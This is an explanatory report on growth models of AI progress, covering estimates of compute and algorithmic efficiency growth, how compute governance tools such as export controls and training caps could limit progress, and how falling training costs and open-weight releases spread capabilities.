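# Growth models of AI progress and what they imply for compute governance and international agreements

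## The inputs to AI progress and the ways governments can limit compute

Growth models of AI progress are mathematical models that explain how fast AI systems improve in terms of how fast the inputs to AI development grow. The main inputs are computing power ("compute"), better algorithms, and the money and labour used to produce both. Economists and AI researchers build these models to forecast progress. The models also matter for policy because compute depends on physical chips housed in buildings, which governments can restrict more easily than ideas.

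Researchers measure compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A model's training compute, T, is the number of FLOP its developer uses in the training run that produces it. The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, produced xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

### Effective compute

Developers can build a better model by using more FLOP or by getting more out of each FLOP. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If developers can match last year's model with a third of the compute, A has tripled. Their example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The training time needed to match its score on the basic text-prediction objective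 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5x a year.

Multiplying the two quantities gives effective compute, A × T, and most growth models assume that capability, C, depends on nothing else:

C = C(A × T)

Under this assumption, a tenfold larger training run and a tenfold more efficient algorithm are interchangeable. A forecasting model that Epoch AI published in 2023 already had this structure. It multiplied investment by the FLOP a dollar buys to get "physical FLOP", then multiplied that by algorithmic progress to get "effective FLOP", which is the physical FLOP a developer would have needed for the same performance if algorithms had never improved.

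The assumption is convenient, but it holds only if algorithmic progress helps small and large training runs equally, which may not be true. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Gundlach and colleagues (2025) that algorithms for the main phase of training have improved faster at the largest scales than at small ones. If so, part of the gain that the formula attributes to A is available only when T is large, and limiting T would also reduce A.

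### Dividing up the growth

Because A and T multiply, so do their growth factors. If training compute grows 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 12x. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so we can calculate each factor's share of the growth: ln 12 = ln 4 + ln 3, or 2.485 = 1.386 + 1.099. Compute accounts for about 56 percent of the total and algorithms for the other 44 percent.

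The accuracy of these shares depends on the growth rates used to calculate them. The 4x is close to what researchers observe for training compute. The 3x is far less certain, since published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5x to 10x a year. Compute's share would rise to 77 percent at 1.5x and fall to 38 percent at 10x.

Training compute grows because budgets get bigger and chips get cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that compute per dollar improves 1.5x a year, spending on hardware grows 2.5x, and algorithmic progress contributes a further 3x. These multiply to 11.25x, which the report rounds down to 10x as a conservative estimate. Measured by the logarithms of the three factors, cheaper hardware accounts for about 17 percent of the combined growth, higher spending for 38 percent and algorithms for 45 percent.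 Bigger budgets have therefore contributed more than twice as much to the growth in compute as cheaper chips have. This matters for forecasting because spending on hardware cannot grow faster than the economy forever.

### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI is the source of most current figures, and all of them are estimates built from public evidence.

| Quantity | Growth a year | Period |
|---|---|---|
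| Training compute of frontier language models | 5x (90 percent interval 4x to 6x) | since 2020 |
| Installed compute, meaning the total stock of AI chips | 3.3x | since 2022 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49x | since 2023 |

The rate for training compute comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of running estimates updated in November 2026, which also puts the growth in training costs at 3.5x a year. The figures are reasonably consistent, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. Part of the extra money pays for longer training runs. Run length has grown by about 1.4x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer runs. It also argues that runs beyond about nine months make little economic sense, and expects runs to reach that length around 2027. Developers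 would then need more chips at once to keep compute growing at the same rate.

The 5x figure is less certain for recent years because leading companies no longer disclose much. Cunningham and colleagues describe data on training compute since 2024 as scarce.

Installed compute, K, has grown more slowly. Epoch AI estimates 3.3x a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and that the chips in operation at the end of the year had the computing power of roughly 16 million Nvidia H100s. (The H100 is a widely used AI chip that serves as a unit of account.) Quarterly sales of new chips, which add to this stock, have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, by Epoch AI's count. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the stock will eventually grow at about the same rate. The most recent annual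 figure for compute capacity in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 2.6x, is already close to that.

Training runs have grown faster than the stock of chips they run on, which can continue only while the leading developers take a rising share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, but that the company still used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating total at the end of 2025. The same analysis gives an example with assumed numbers. If two leading companies start with 20 percent of the world's compute and grow 4x a year while the world grows 3x, they double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80 percent within five. After that, sustaining 4x growth would require worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from a starting point near $1 trillion. Compute growth at the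 frontier may well slow within a few years even without government action, so any estimate of what a cap on compute would achieve should assume that slower path rather than indefinite growth of 5x a year.

### Where better algorithms come from

Splitting growth into shares describes the past but doesn't show what would happen to A if T stopped growing. Predicting that requires a model that includes how people produce ideas.

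Most authors borrow a growth model from economics based on elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. For example, if a laboratory's output is proportional to the square root of its staff, 1 percent more staff yields about 0.5 percent more output, so the elasticity is 0.5. Doubling the staff raises output by only 41 percent.

The economist Charles Jones supplied the standard equation. Earlier models had implied that an economy doing more research would grow permanently faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this, and proposed a modified model. Applied to AI, with R for research effort, it reads:

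dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × R^λ

The left side is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency rises. The exponent λ is the elasticity of that rate with respect to research effort at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate. If λ is below 1, some of the extra effort is wasted, for instance because teams duplicate each other's work.

The exponent β describes how past progress affects new progress. Its meaning is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of A:

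g_A ∝ R^λ × A^(−β)

If β is zero, constant effort keeps A growing at a constant percentage rate. If β is above zero, the same effort produces slower percentage growth as A rises, which is what it means for ideas to get harder to find. If β is below zero, progress would speed up even without more researchers or chips.

In a calculation with assumed values, freezing research effort greatly slows algorithmic progress but does not stop it. Let λ and β both equal 1, and suppose A initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year. If research effort also triples every year, A keeps tripling and is 243 times higher after five years. If effort stays at its initial level, A rises by the same absolute amount each year instead of compounding, and is only about 6.5 times higher after five years.

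When A and R both grow steadily, the equation reduces to g_A / g_R = λ / β. This ratio is the return to research, and researchers can try to estimate it. A return of 1 means that efficiency grows as fast as effort. Cunningham and colleagues use that value in their rough calibration. They take a tripling of A from one published estimate and assume a tripling of R, because nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research spending.

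The evidence that β exceeds zero is good for established industries. Bloom and colleagues (2020) examined fields from agriculture to semiconductors, and their results imply that steady progress in those fields takes ever more research. The evidence for AI is weaker because the record is short and the inputs are poorly measured. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) surveyed the methods for estimating the Jones equation, with case studies that include software, and concluded that serious obstacles remain.

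Jones meant R to represent human researchers, but for AI, R should also include experimental compute, E, which developers use to test ideas outside the final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. Chips therefore enter the model through both T and R. A limit on chips might slow algorithmic progress as well as training, depending on how well researchers can do without experiments.

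### Measuring capability

All of this needs some number for C, and two are in common use.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. This unit is intuitive, and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) used similar terms to report that AI agents could reliably do some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. However, a time horizon depends on the tasks in the test, and it becomes less informative once models can finish the longest of them.

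The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The pace was 6 points a year for models without this feature, according to Epoch AI. But a single score doesn't show how a model's abilities vary across fields. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest ECI in September 2026, at 166, yet scored 164 on the software engineering version of the index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

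Cunningham and colleagues use the index to quantify C(A × T). From Epoch's data, they derive an elasticity of about 6.5 when capability is defined as the exponential of the ECI. This means a tenfold increase in training compute corresponds to about 15 more ECI points, and the 12x a year in the earlier example corresponds to about 16. The observed increase of 14 is close, but this is weaker support than it seems because both figures rely on Epoch's data, and the same calculation greatly overestimates the slower pace of non-reasoning models.

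### Compute governance

Compute governance is the use of law, regulation or treaty to observe and limit AI development through the chips and data centres it needs. Its appeal comes from a practical asymmetry between T and A.

Few companies design AI chips. Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of total AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's for much of the rest, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how outsiders can estimate sales from earnings reports and company disclosures. For the last quarter of 2024, the estimate for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips is about 681,000 units, with a 90 percent range of 580,000 to 797,000. The data centres that house the chips are hard to hide. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.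 Epoch AI tracks construction through satellite images and permits, and uses customs records to estimate how much compute each country has. By September 2026, its *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute across 86 sites. A government with powers of inspection could presumably do better than a private organisation using public data.

Algorithmic advances are harder to trace than compute because they are knowledge, which can travel in a short file or in the memory of a researcher who changes jobs. Outsiders also struggle to measure how much algorithms have improved overall. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns in the field.

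Governments can know where chips are without knowing whether they are training a new model or serving customers. Chip counts are also least reliable for the chips a treaty might most need to track. Epoch AI warns against taking its ranges for Huawei's chips too literally, because it lacks the revenue data that support the Nvidia estimates.

Governments have several tools, some of which only gather information. Reporting rules require developers or data-centre owners to disclose large training runs or large holdings of chips. Chip tracking goes further and records who owns each chip and where it is. Training-compute thresholds, which existing laws use, set the amount of training FLOP above which a rule, reporting requirement or ban applies.

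Other tools restrict compute directly. Export controls bar companies from selling advanced chips to a rival country, which slows the growth of its installed compute. Some chips still get through. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI finds consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A cap limits either the size of any one training run or the stock of chips that a company or country may hold. A limit on training runs leaves compute for experiments unrestricted, while a limit on the stock constrains both training and experiments. The most demanding tool is a verified pause, in which rival countries agree to stop some or all frontier development and let each other check that they have stopped.

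All of these tools act on chips, and none acts directly on algorithms. How much they could slow AI progress depends on the quantities in the equations: compute's share of past growth, the values of λ and β, and the weight of experimental compute in research.

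## How fast algorithms improve

Researchers have to estimate algorithmic efficiency indirectly. They measure how much capability has risen, work out how much of the rise comes from growth in training compute, and credit the remainder to algorithms. Economists estimate productivity in much the same way, as the part of an economy's growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. In both fields, anything researchers leave out or measure badly ends up in the remainder, so published figures for "algorithmic progress" also include the effect of better training data and some error.

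### Calculating the remainder

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to compare models with equal training compute. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and its gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about the same amount of compute to train, but the newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Extra compute can't explain the gap. To express the gap as a gain in efficiency, researchers look at how MMLU scores rise with training compute across other GPT models and estimate how much more compute GPT-3 would have needed to match the newer model. They then convert that factor to an annual rate over the time between the two releases. Anson Ho uses this pair in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (February 2026), an essay for Epoch AI, and estimates a gain of 2x to 5x a year. Over five years, those rates compound to 32x and about 3,100x, so the estimate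 is very uncertain even for a well-matched pair.

Most pairs of models differ in training compute too, and the general method has to subtract its effect. Let γ be the elasticity of capability with respect to effective compute, and let each growth rate be the natural logarithm of a yearly factor. Then:

g_C = γ × (g_T + g_A), and so g_A = g_C / γ − g_T

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applied this equation using METR's time horizon to measure capability. It estimated γ from two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods, so differences within a family mostly reflect compute. The paper estimated γ at 0.454 and algorithmic progress at about 3.5x a year (95 percent interval roughly 1.9x to 37x).

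A calculation with round inputs shows why the interval is so wide. If time horizons double every seven months, g_C is 1.19, and dividing by a γ of 0.454 gives 2.62. Subtracting 1.39 for training compute that grows 4x a year leaves 1.23, or algorithmic progress of 3.4x a year. The same inputs would give 1.8x with a γ of 0.6 and 7.4x with a γ of 0.35. Two model families provide only weak evidence for narrowing γ beyond that range.

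### The main estimates

The historical baseline comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They assembled published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predict text from Wikipedia or from Penn Treebank, an older collection. They then fitted an equation for the prediction error, L:

L = a / (N × e^(nt))^p + b / (D × e^(mt))^q

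Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), D is the amount of training text and t is time in years. The rates n and m describe how quickly better algorithms make each parameter and each piece of text more effective, and the remaining letters are constants. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate n + m.

By this method, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year (range 1.8x to 6.3x), which most later authors round to 3x. Epoch AI reports that a recalculation with updated data gave the same central figure but a much wider interval, from 1.5x to 64x.

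The equation also assumes that all labs have equally good algorithms at any given time. Anson Ho, the study's first author, now calls this clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that the assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

Ho and a different group of co-authors estimated the rate of algorithmic progress again in December 2025 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of text prediction. Their main method gives 6x a year, with intervals ranging from 2x to 50x depending on which model family is used to relate compute to capability. Epoch AI reports that a second statistical method gave 20x, and that direct comparison of models at similar levels gave about 10x, with individual results between 2x and 400x.

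In the February 2026 essay, Anson Ho's best guess is 10x a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x. The figure is a judgement rather than the result of any single calculation. It covers all training compute, including the later stages of training that most studies barely capture. Ho concedes that the estimate might change from day to day.

Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate is higher still. Scher took a range of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, Scher identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the falling compute. The median rate across scores is 16x a year, and an average weighted by Scher's judgement is close to 60x. Rates for individual scores range from 2x to about 30,000x, because some lines are fitted to only a few models released within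 months of each other.

Epoch AI gives an example of how badly extrapolating from two models can go wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would compound to more than 200 million-fold in a year. Scher doesn't take the raw results literally either, and expects progress of about 20x a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 200x.

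One critic objected that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 drove Scher's result. Many observers believe the developers of both models used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. If so, the next model to match them would look like a leap in efficiency even if the best laboratories had learned nothing new. When Scher repeated the analysis without the two models, the median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x. The critic then accepted that the objection was wrong.

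Some efficient models, such as OpenAI's o1, are also missing from the data because leading companies disclose so little, so less efficient models serve as the starting point. This problem is harder to fix. Still, the two sides' forecasts were closer than their argument suggests. For the year to September 2026, Scher forecast a 20x fall in the compute needed to reach one high score, and the critic forecast about 13x.

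| Estimate | Rate a year | Interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x (95 percent) | Text prediction, 2012–2023, pre-training only |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5x | 1.9x to 37x (95 percent) | Time horizon, some post-training included |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6x | 2x to 50x (95 percent, across model families) | Epoch Capabilities Index, mostly pre-training |
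| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | 10x | 2x to 50x (80 percent) | Judgement, all training compute |
| Scher | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x (80 percent, around a best guess of 20x) | Catch-up to levels already reached |

### Why the estimates differ

The intervals overlap so much that the estimates may not conflict. But the estimates also measure different things, and the largest gap is between Scher's figures and the rest.

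Scher measured catch-up, which is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability level that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the increase, due to better algorithms, in the best capability a developer can get from a given amount of compute. Catch-up is easier to measure because it requires only release dates, scores and compute estimates. Measuring frontier progress requires a guess about something that never happened, such as how well a model with 2019 algorithms would perform if trained with 2026 compute.

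Catch-up should also be faster. The first developer to reach a new level shows that it is possible, and often reveals something about how. Followers can also use the leader's model as a teacher through distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and used 3 percent of the compute. That is a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but it excludes the compute that went into the teacher. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to imitate, so distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities without producing new ones.

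The estimates also cover different stages of training. Pre-training is the main phase, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training is everything after that, including the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. The baseline study omits post-training, and later studies capture only part of it because companies publish little about how much compute post-training uses.

The omission could matter a lot. Ho and Berg (2025), whose estimate appears in the Epoch AI essay, put the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10x on science and mathematics benchmarks. If developers had made that gain evenly over two years, it would have been 3.2x a year. Multiplied by the 3x a year from pre-training, that would give 9.5x, very close to Anson Ho's guess for the whole process. The two-year period is an assumption, and a one-off gain like this would stop contributing once every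 developer had adopted it. Reasoning models also use much more compute when they answer questions, which T does not include.

Finally, benchmark scores can exaggerate progress. Developers may train models for popular tests in ways that don't improve performance on other work, and test questions are more likely to appear in newer models' training data. Both problems probably inflate the estimates based on recent benchmarks more than the one based on text prediction.

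### Gains that depend on scale

Rates as high as 10x a year are hard to square with what developers have changed in their models. At that rate, efficiency would have risen about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024. Yet Epoch AI notes that the two are not all that different as algorithms. Even the baseline study's trend implies a gain of about 22,000x over roughly a decade, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge they never observed directly. They also warned that some innovations might help only large models.

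Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the missing gains by experiment. They started with a small modern language model, swapped out one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. The separate effects multiply to a gain of 21.7x over an older type of network, but the researchers measured only 7.9x when they tested the changes together. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, including better data, brought the total to about 76x, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

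They then compared how two types of network improve as compute grows. The older type, the LSTM, was standard in language modelling before the transformer, which was introduced in 2017 and now underlies almost all language models. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy performance target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The advantage grows with scale, so a developer with a larger budget gets more out of the same invention.

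Extending these trends to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360x since 2012. The switch to transformers accounts for 352x. Another 3.7x comes from a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more training text, a gain that also grows with scale. The remaining improvements multiply to only about 2.6x. The total works out to 2.1x a year, still below the baseline study's rate.

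Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as progress of 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at frontier scale. The first rate is equivalent to 76x over eleven years. The second is somewhat above the 2.1x in the current version of the paper, which suggests how uncertain these rates are. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the frontier figure extrapolates a trend across five orders of magnitude. It also depends on how well the researchers tuned the LSTMs, for which they had little earlier work to follow.

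If the finding holds, algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. The efficiency advantage of these models grows by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at about 2x when measured against ordinary transformers. Developers could therefore keep recording exponential progress against an old baseline without improving on current methods.

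### What scale changes in the models

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues use two toy models to show what is at stake. The first is the usual assumption in its simplest form:

C = A × T

The second is an extreme version of dependence on scale, in which algorithms help only as far as there is compute to exploit them:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T both start at 1 and triple every year. In either model, capability rises ninefold a year. A researcher who calculated A by dividing C by T would find in both cases that A triples every year, and would credit half the progress to algorithms. Past data of this kind can't distinguish the two models.

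The two models differ when T stops growing. If T stays at 1 while A keeps tripling every year, capability after five years is 243 times higher in the first model but still 1 in the second. In the second model, better algorithms accumulate unused, and they would raise capability quickly if compute became available again. For example, if A had reached 9 while T was held at 3, tripling T would raise capability ninefold.

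The truth is presumably somewhere between the two models. Gundlach and colleagues found some gains at every scale they tested, which the second model rules out when compute is the binding limit. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence against the first model conclusive, which seems too strong for a result that relies on such a long extrapolation. They also suggest that the past may be a poor guide. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because their employers kept buying more chips. Under a lasting limit on compute, researchers would have good reason to look for algorithms that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

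### Better data

Another explanation is that most of the progress comes from data. Beren Millidge argued this in 2025, and Anson Ho sets out the argument in the Epoch AI essay. Early language models learned from largely unfiltered web pages. Developers now filter and mix their sources carefully, and use other models to generate large amounts of synthetic text for the tasks they want a new model to do well. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data-related costs, including the simulated tasks they use for reinforcement learning. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

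The equation in the baseline study measures reductions in the text a model needs to reach the same performance, but Ho and colleagues could not tell whether the text had improved or the algorithms had made better use of it.

Pre-training data alone probably can't explain gains in the thousands. In a large comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, although the creators of one newer dataset claimed a 10x gain. Synthetic data and distillation could account for much more, but several studies tried to exclude models that depend on them and still found rapid progress. The data explanation is stronger for the most recent period. Anson Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with algorithms that only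 help at larger scale.

The two kinds of progress have different limits, which matters for forecasting. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pre-training text gives a one-time boost, while developers can keep expanding post-training data and may be able to automate its production. If they are right, data could remain a source of progress when T is fixed. Some of that progress would depend on compute that the usual definition of T leaves out, since generating synthetic text takes chips and often a larger model.

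### Choosing an estimate

The frontier estimates of 3.5x to 10x a year are the right ones for forecasts in which training compute keeps growing at roughly its past rate. These estimates depend on scale, but that causes little error here because the conditions that produced them continue. The 3x figure suits the narrower task of attributing past pre-training progress to its sources.

If followers can learn from existing models, a regulator needs the catch-up rate to estimate how soon a known capability will take little compute to reach. The choice of rate makes a large difference to any training-compute threshold. The compute needed for a given capability would fall a hundredfold in about 20 months at Scher's median of 16x a year, but in a little over four years at 3x. For a developer with little compute and no access to stronger models, 1.5x a year may be more accurate, and the same fall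 would take more than eleven years.

None of the published rates directly measures how fast A would grow if T stopped growing, which is what matters most for a freeze on compute. The frontier estimates are probably too high, since they include gains that arrived only because training runs got bigger. The best evidence for a lower rate comes from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Without the switch to transformers, the gains they identified at 2023 scale multiply to less than 10x over eleven years, or about 1.2x a year, although that total leaves out better data and all of post-training. Progress under a freeze would therefore depend heavily on whether researchers made another discovery as important as the transformer, and whether they could recognise it without larger experiments.

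## How cheaper training spreads capabilities

Better algorithms and cheaper chips let the richest developers build more capable models and let developers with much smaller budgets achieve older capabilities. A government worried about a dangerous capability needs to know who is likely to reach it first and how soon others will follow. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) addresses both questions with a simple model.

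### The access effect and the performance effect

The model starts with money. Let I be the dollars a developer spends on training compute and H the number of FLOP a dollar buys. Then T = H × I, and:

C = C(A × H × I)

The product A × H is compute investment efficiency, the amount of effective compute each dollar buys. It rises when chips get cheaper and when algorithms improve. Pilz and colleagues don't specify the shape of their functions, so multiplying the terms is an added assumption, the same one that underlies effective compute.

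Suppose that some ability, such as finding flaws in software, appears once effective compute reaches a level X. The smallest budget that achieves this is:

I = X / (A × H)

As A × H grows, the required budget shrinks and more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. If a developer's budget stays fixed, its effective compute grows at the same rate as A × H, so it gets a better model for the same money. This is the performance effect, and it benefits the richest developer as well as the poorest.

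If all developers have equally good chips and algorithms, one with a tenth of the leader's budget always has a tenth of the leader's effective compute. It never catches up, but it reaches each level that the leader has reached after a fixed delay:

delay = ln(leader's budget / follower's budget) / (g_A + g_H)

### A worked example

The paper doesn't quantify this delay, so the rates and budgets in this example are assumptions. If H, the computing power a dollar buys, doubles every two years, it grows 1.41x a year. If algorithms also improve 3x a year, the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year. A capability that first costs $1 billion would then cost $10 million about 3.2 years later. By that time, a leader still spending $1 billion would have 100 times its original effective compute.

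Pilz and colleagues cite two cases consistent with this rate. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8x a year. In 2022, the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the 2020 price, a fall of about 3.2x a year. The hundredfold fall in cost would take about 18 months if algorithms improved 16x a year instead of 3x, and about six years if they improved 1.5x a year.

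Pilz and colleagues imagine three kinds of developer: large investors at the frontier, well-funded companies that don't try to advance the frontier, and individuals or academic groups with very little compute. Suppose these developers spend $1 billion, $50 million and $100,000 respectively. At the assumed rates, the company reaches a new capability 2.1 years after the leader, and the academic group reaches it 6.4 years after the leader. When the company reaches it, the leader has 20 times the effective compute that capability requires, and may already have found a more dangerous one.

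In practice, the leader's budget grows over time. Epoch AI estimates that training costs at the frontier have grown about 3.5x a year. At that rate, a capability the leader first reaches a year later would cost $3.5 billion, and that cost would take about 4.1 years to fall to $10 million. Leading companies also keep their best algorithms secret and sometimes design their own chips, so A and H are higher for them than for others. Both factors suggest that small developers training their own models will fall further behind.

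### The warning period

Most dangerous capabilities probably require high performance, so the largest investors are likely to encounter them first. Governments then have some time before these capabilities reach malicious or careless users. Pilz and colleagues call this time the critical period, and most of their policy advice is about how to use it well.

They want governments to require large developers to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find. With that information, governments could restrict other things an attacker needs, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Developers could use their stronger models to build defences, such as tools that find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. These measures depend on someone noticing the capability. The rest of society gets no warning if a developer keeps its findings to itself, and a developer that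 tests poorly may learn what its model can do only after the public has access to it.

The largest investors won't always be the first to develop a capability. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues note that similar biological tools could help someone develop a weapon. A small laboratory could train such a tool without coming near a training-compute threshold, and might do so before any richer developer.

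Some capabilities also favour attackers so strongly that a warning is of limited use. Defenders with a very capable protein predictor may not find a cure for a toxic agent that attackers designed with a weaker one. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz suggest that governments may need to "buy time" in such cases, partly by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute. The same problem arises with a model that its developer can't control. The leading developer might refuse to deploy it, but falling costs would let more developers build their own version. A voluntary pause among a few leading companies would therefore become less effective the longer it lasted.

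### Where the model can fail

The leader keeps its advantage only if extra effective compute still brings useful improvements. Classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement has had little value since. At a ceiling like this, the performance effect disappears while the access effect continues, so followers catch up. A general-purpose model can reach a ceiling on one task while still improving on others. If a model is already good enough for a particular attack, the attacker gains little from a better one. Defenders may then have no advantage in quality, although a rich developer could still run many more copies of its model than an attacker.

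Winner-take-all markets affect profits more than the spread of capabilities. A leading company can remain dominant after rivals have matched its models by tying customers to its products or using early revenue to cut costs. In direct contests such as financial trading and lawsuits, even a slightly better model may be worth a lot. Neither advantage makes it more expensive to train a model at last year's level. But these advantages do give the leader money and a reason to keep spending, which probably helps regulators by keeping the frontier in the hands of a few identifiable companies.

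The release or theft of an AI model's weights, the learned parameters that determine how it behaves, is a more serious problem for this account, because Pilz and colleagues initially assume that developers can use only the capabilities of models they train themselves. Anyone with the weights can skip the training cost and pay only to run the model. In the worked example, the academic group waits 6.4 years if it has to train its own model. The wait falls to 2.1 years if the company in the middle publishes its weights, and to zero if the leader's weights are published or stolen. Companies can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, but if they only offer access over the internet, they can still monitor customers and withdraw the model.

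### How far behind open-weight models are

Many developers, including some of the strongest Chinese companies, now publish their models' weights. The delay between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is therefore a better guide to the warning period than the cost of training is.

Epoch AI measured this delay with the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2025 and again in May 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous capabilities, covers their ability to carry out cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later result from a cyber version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The most recent figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

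| Source | Date | Basis | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability, since January 2023 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability | About 3 months for the best Chinese model, 6 for the best American one |

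These delays are far shorter than the ones in the worked example. With costs falling 4.2x a year, the model would predict a four-month delay if the leader's budget were only 1.6 times the follower's. The real differences in compute appear to be much larger. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 11 times as much. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. If algorithms improved by 3x a year, an elevenfold saving in training compute would take 2.2 years.

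This comparison covers only one pair of models, and Epoch AI marks the GPT-5 estimate as speculative. Still, it suggests that followers do much more than wait for the general progress that the growth model describes. They may, for instance, distill the leader's models. The companies behind the best open-weight models are also large developers. Once they release a model's weights, individuals get a capability that they could not have afforded to train until years later.

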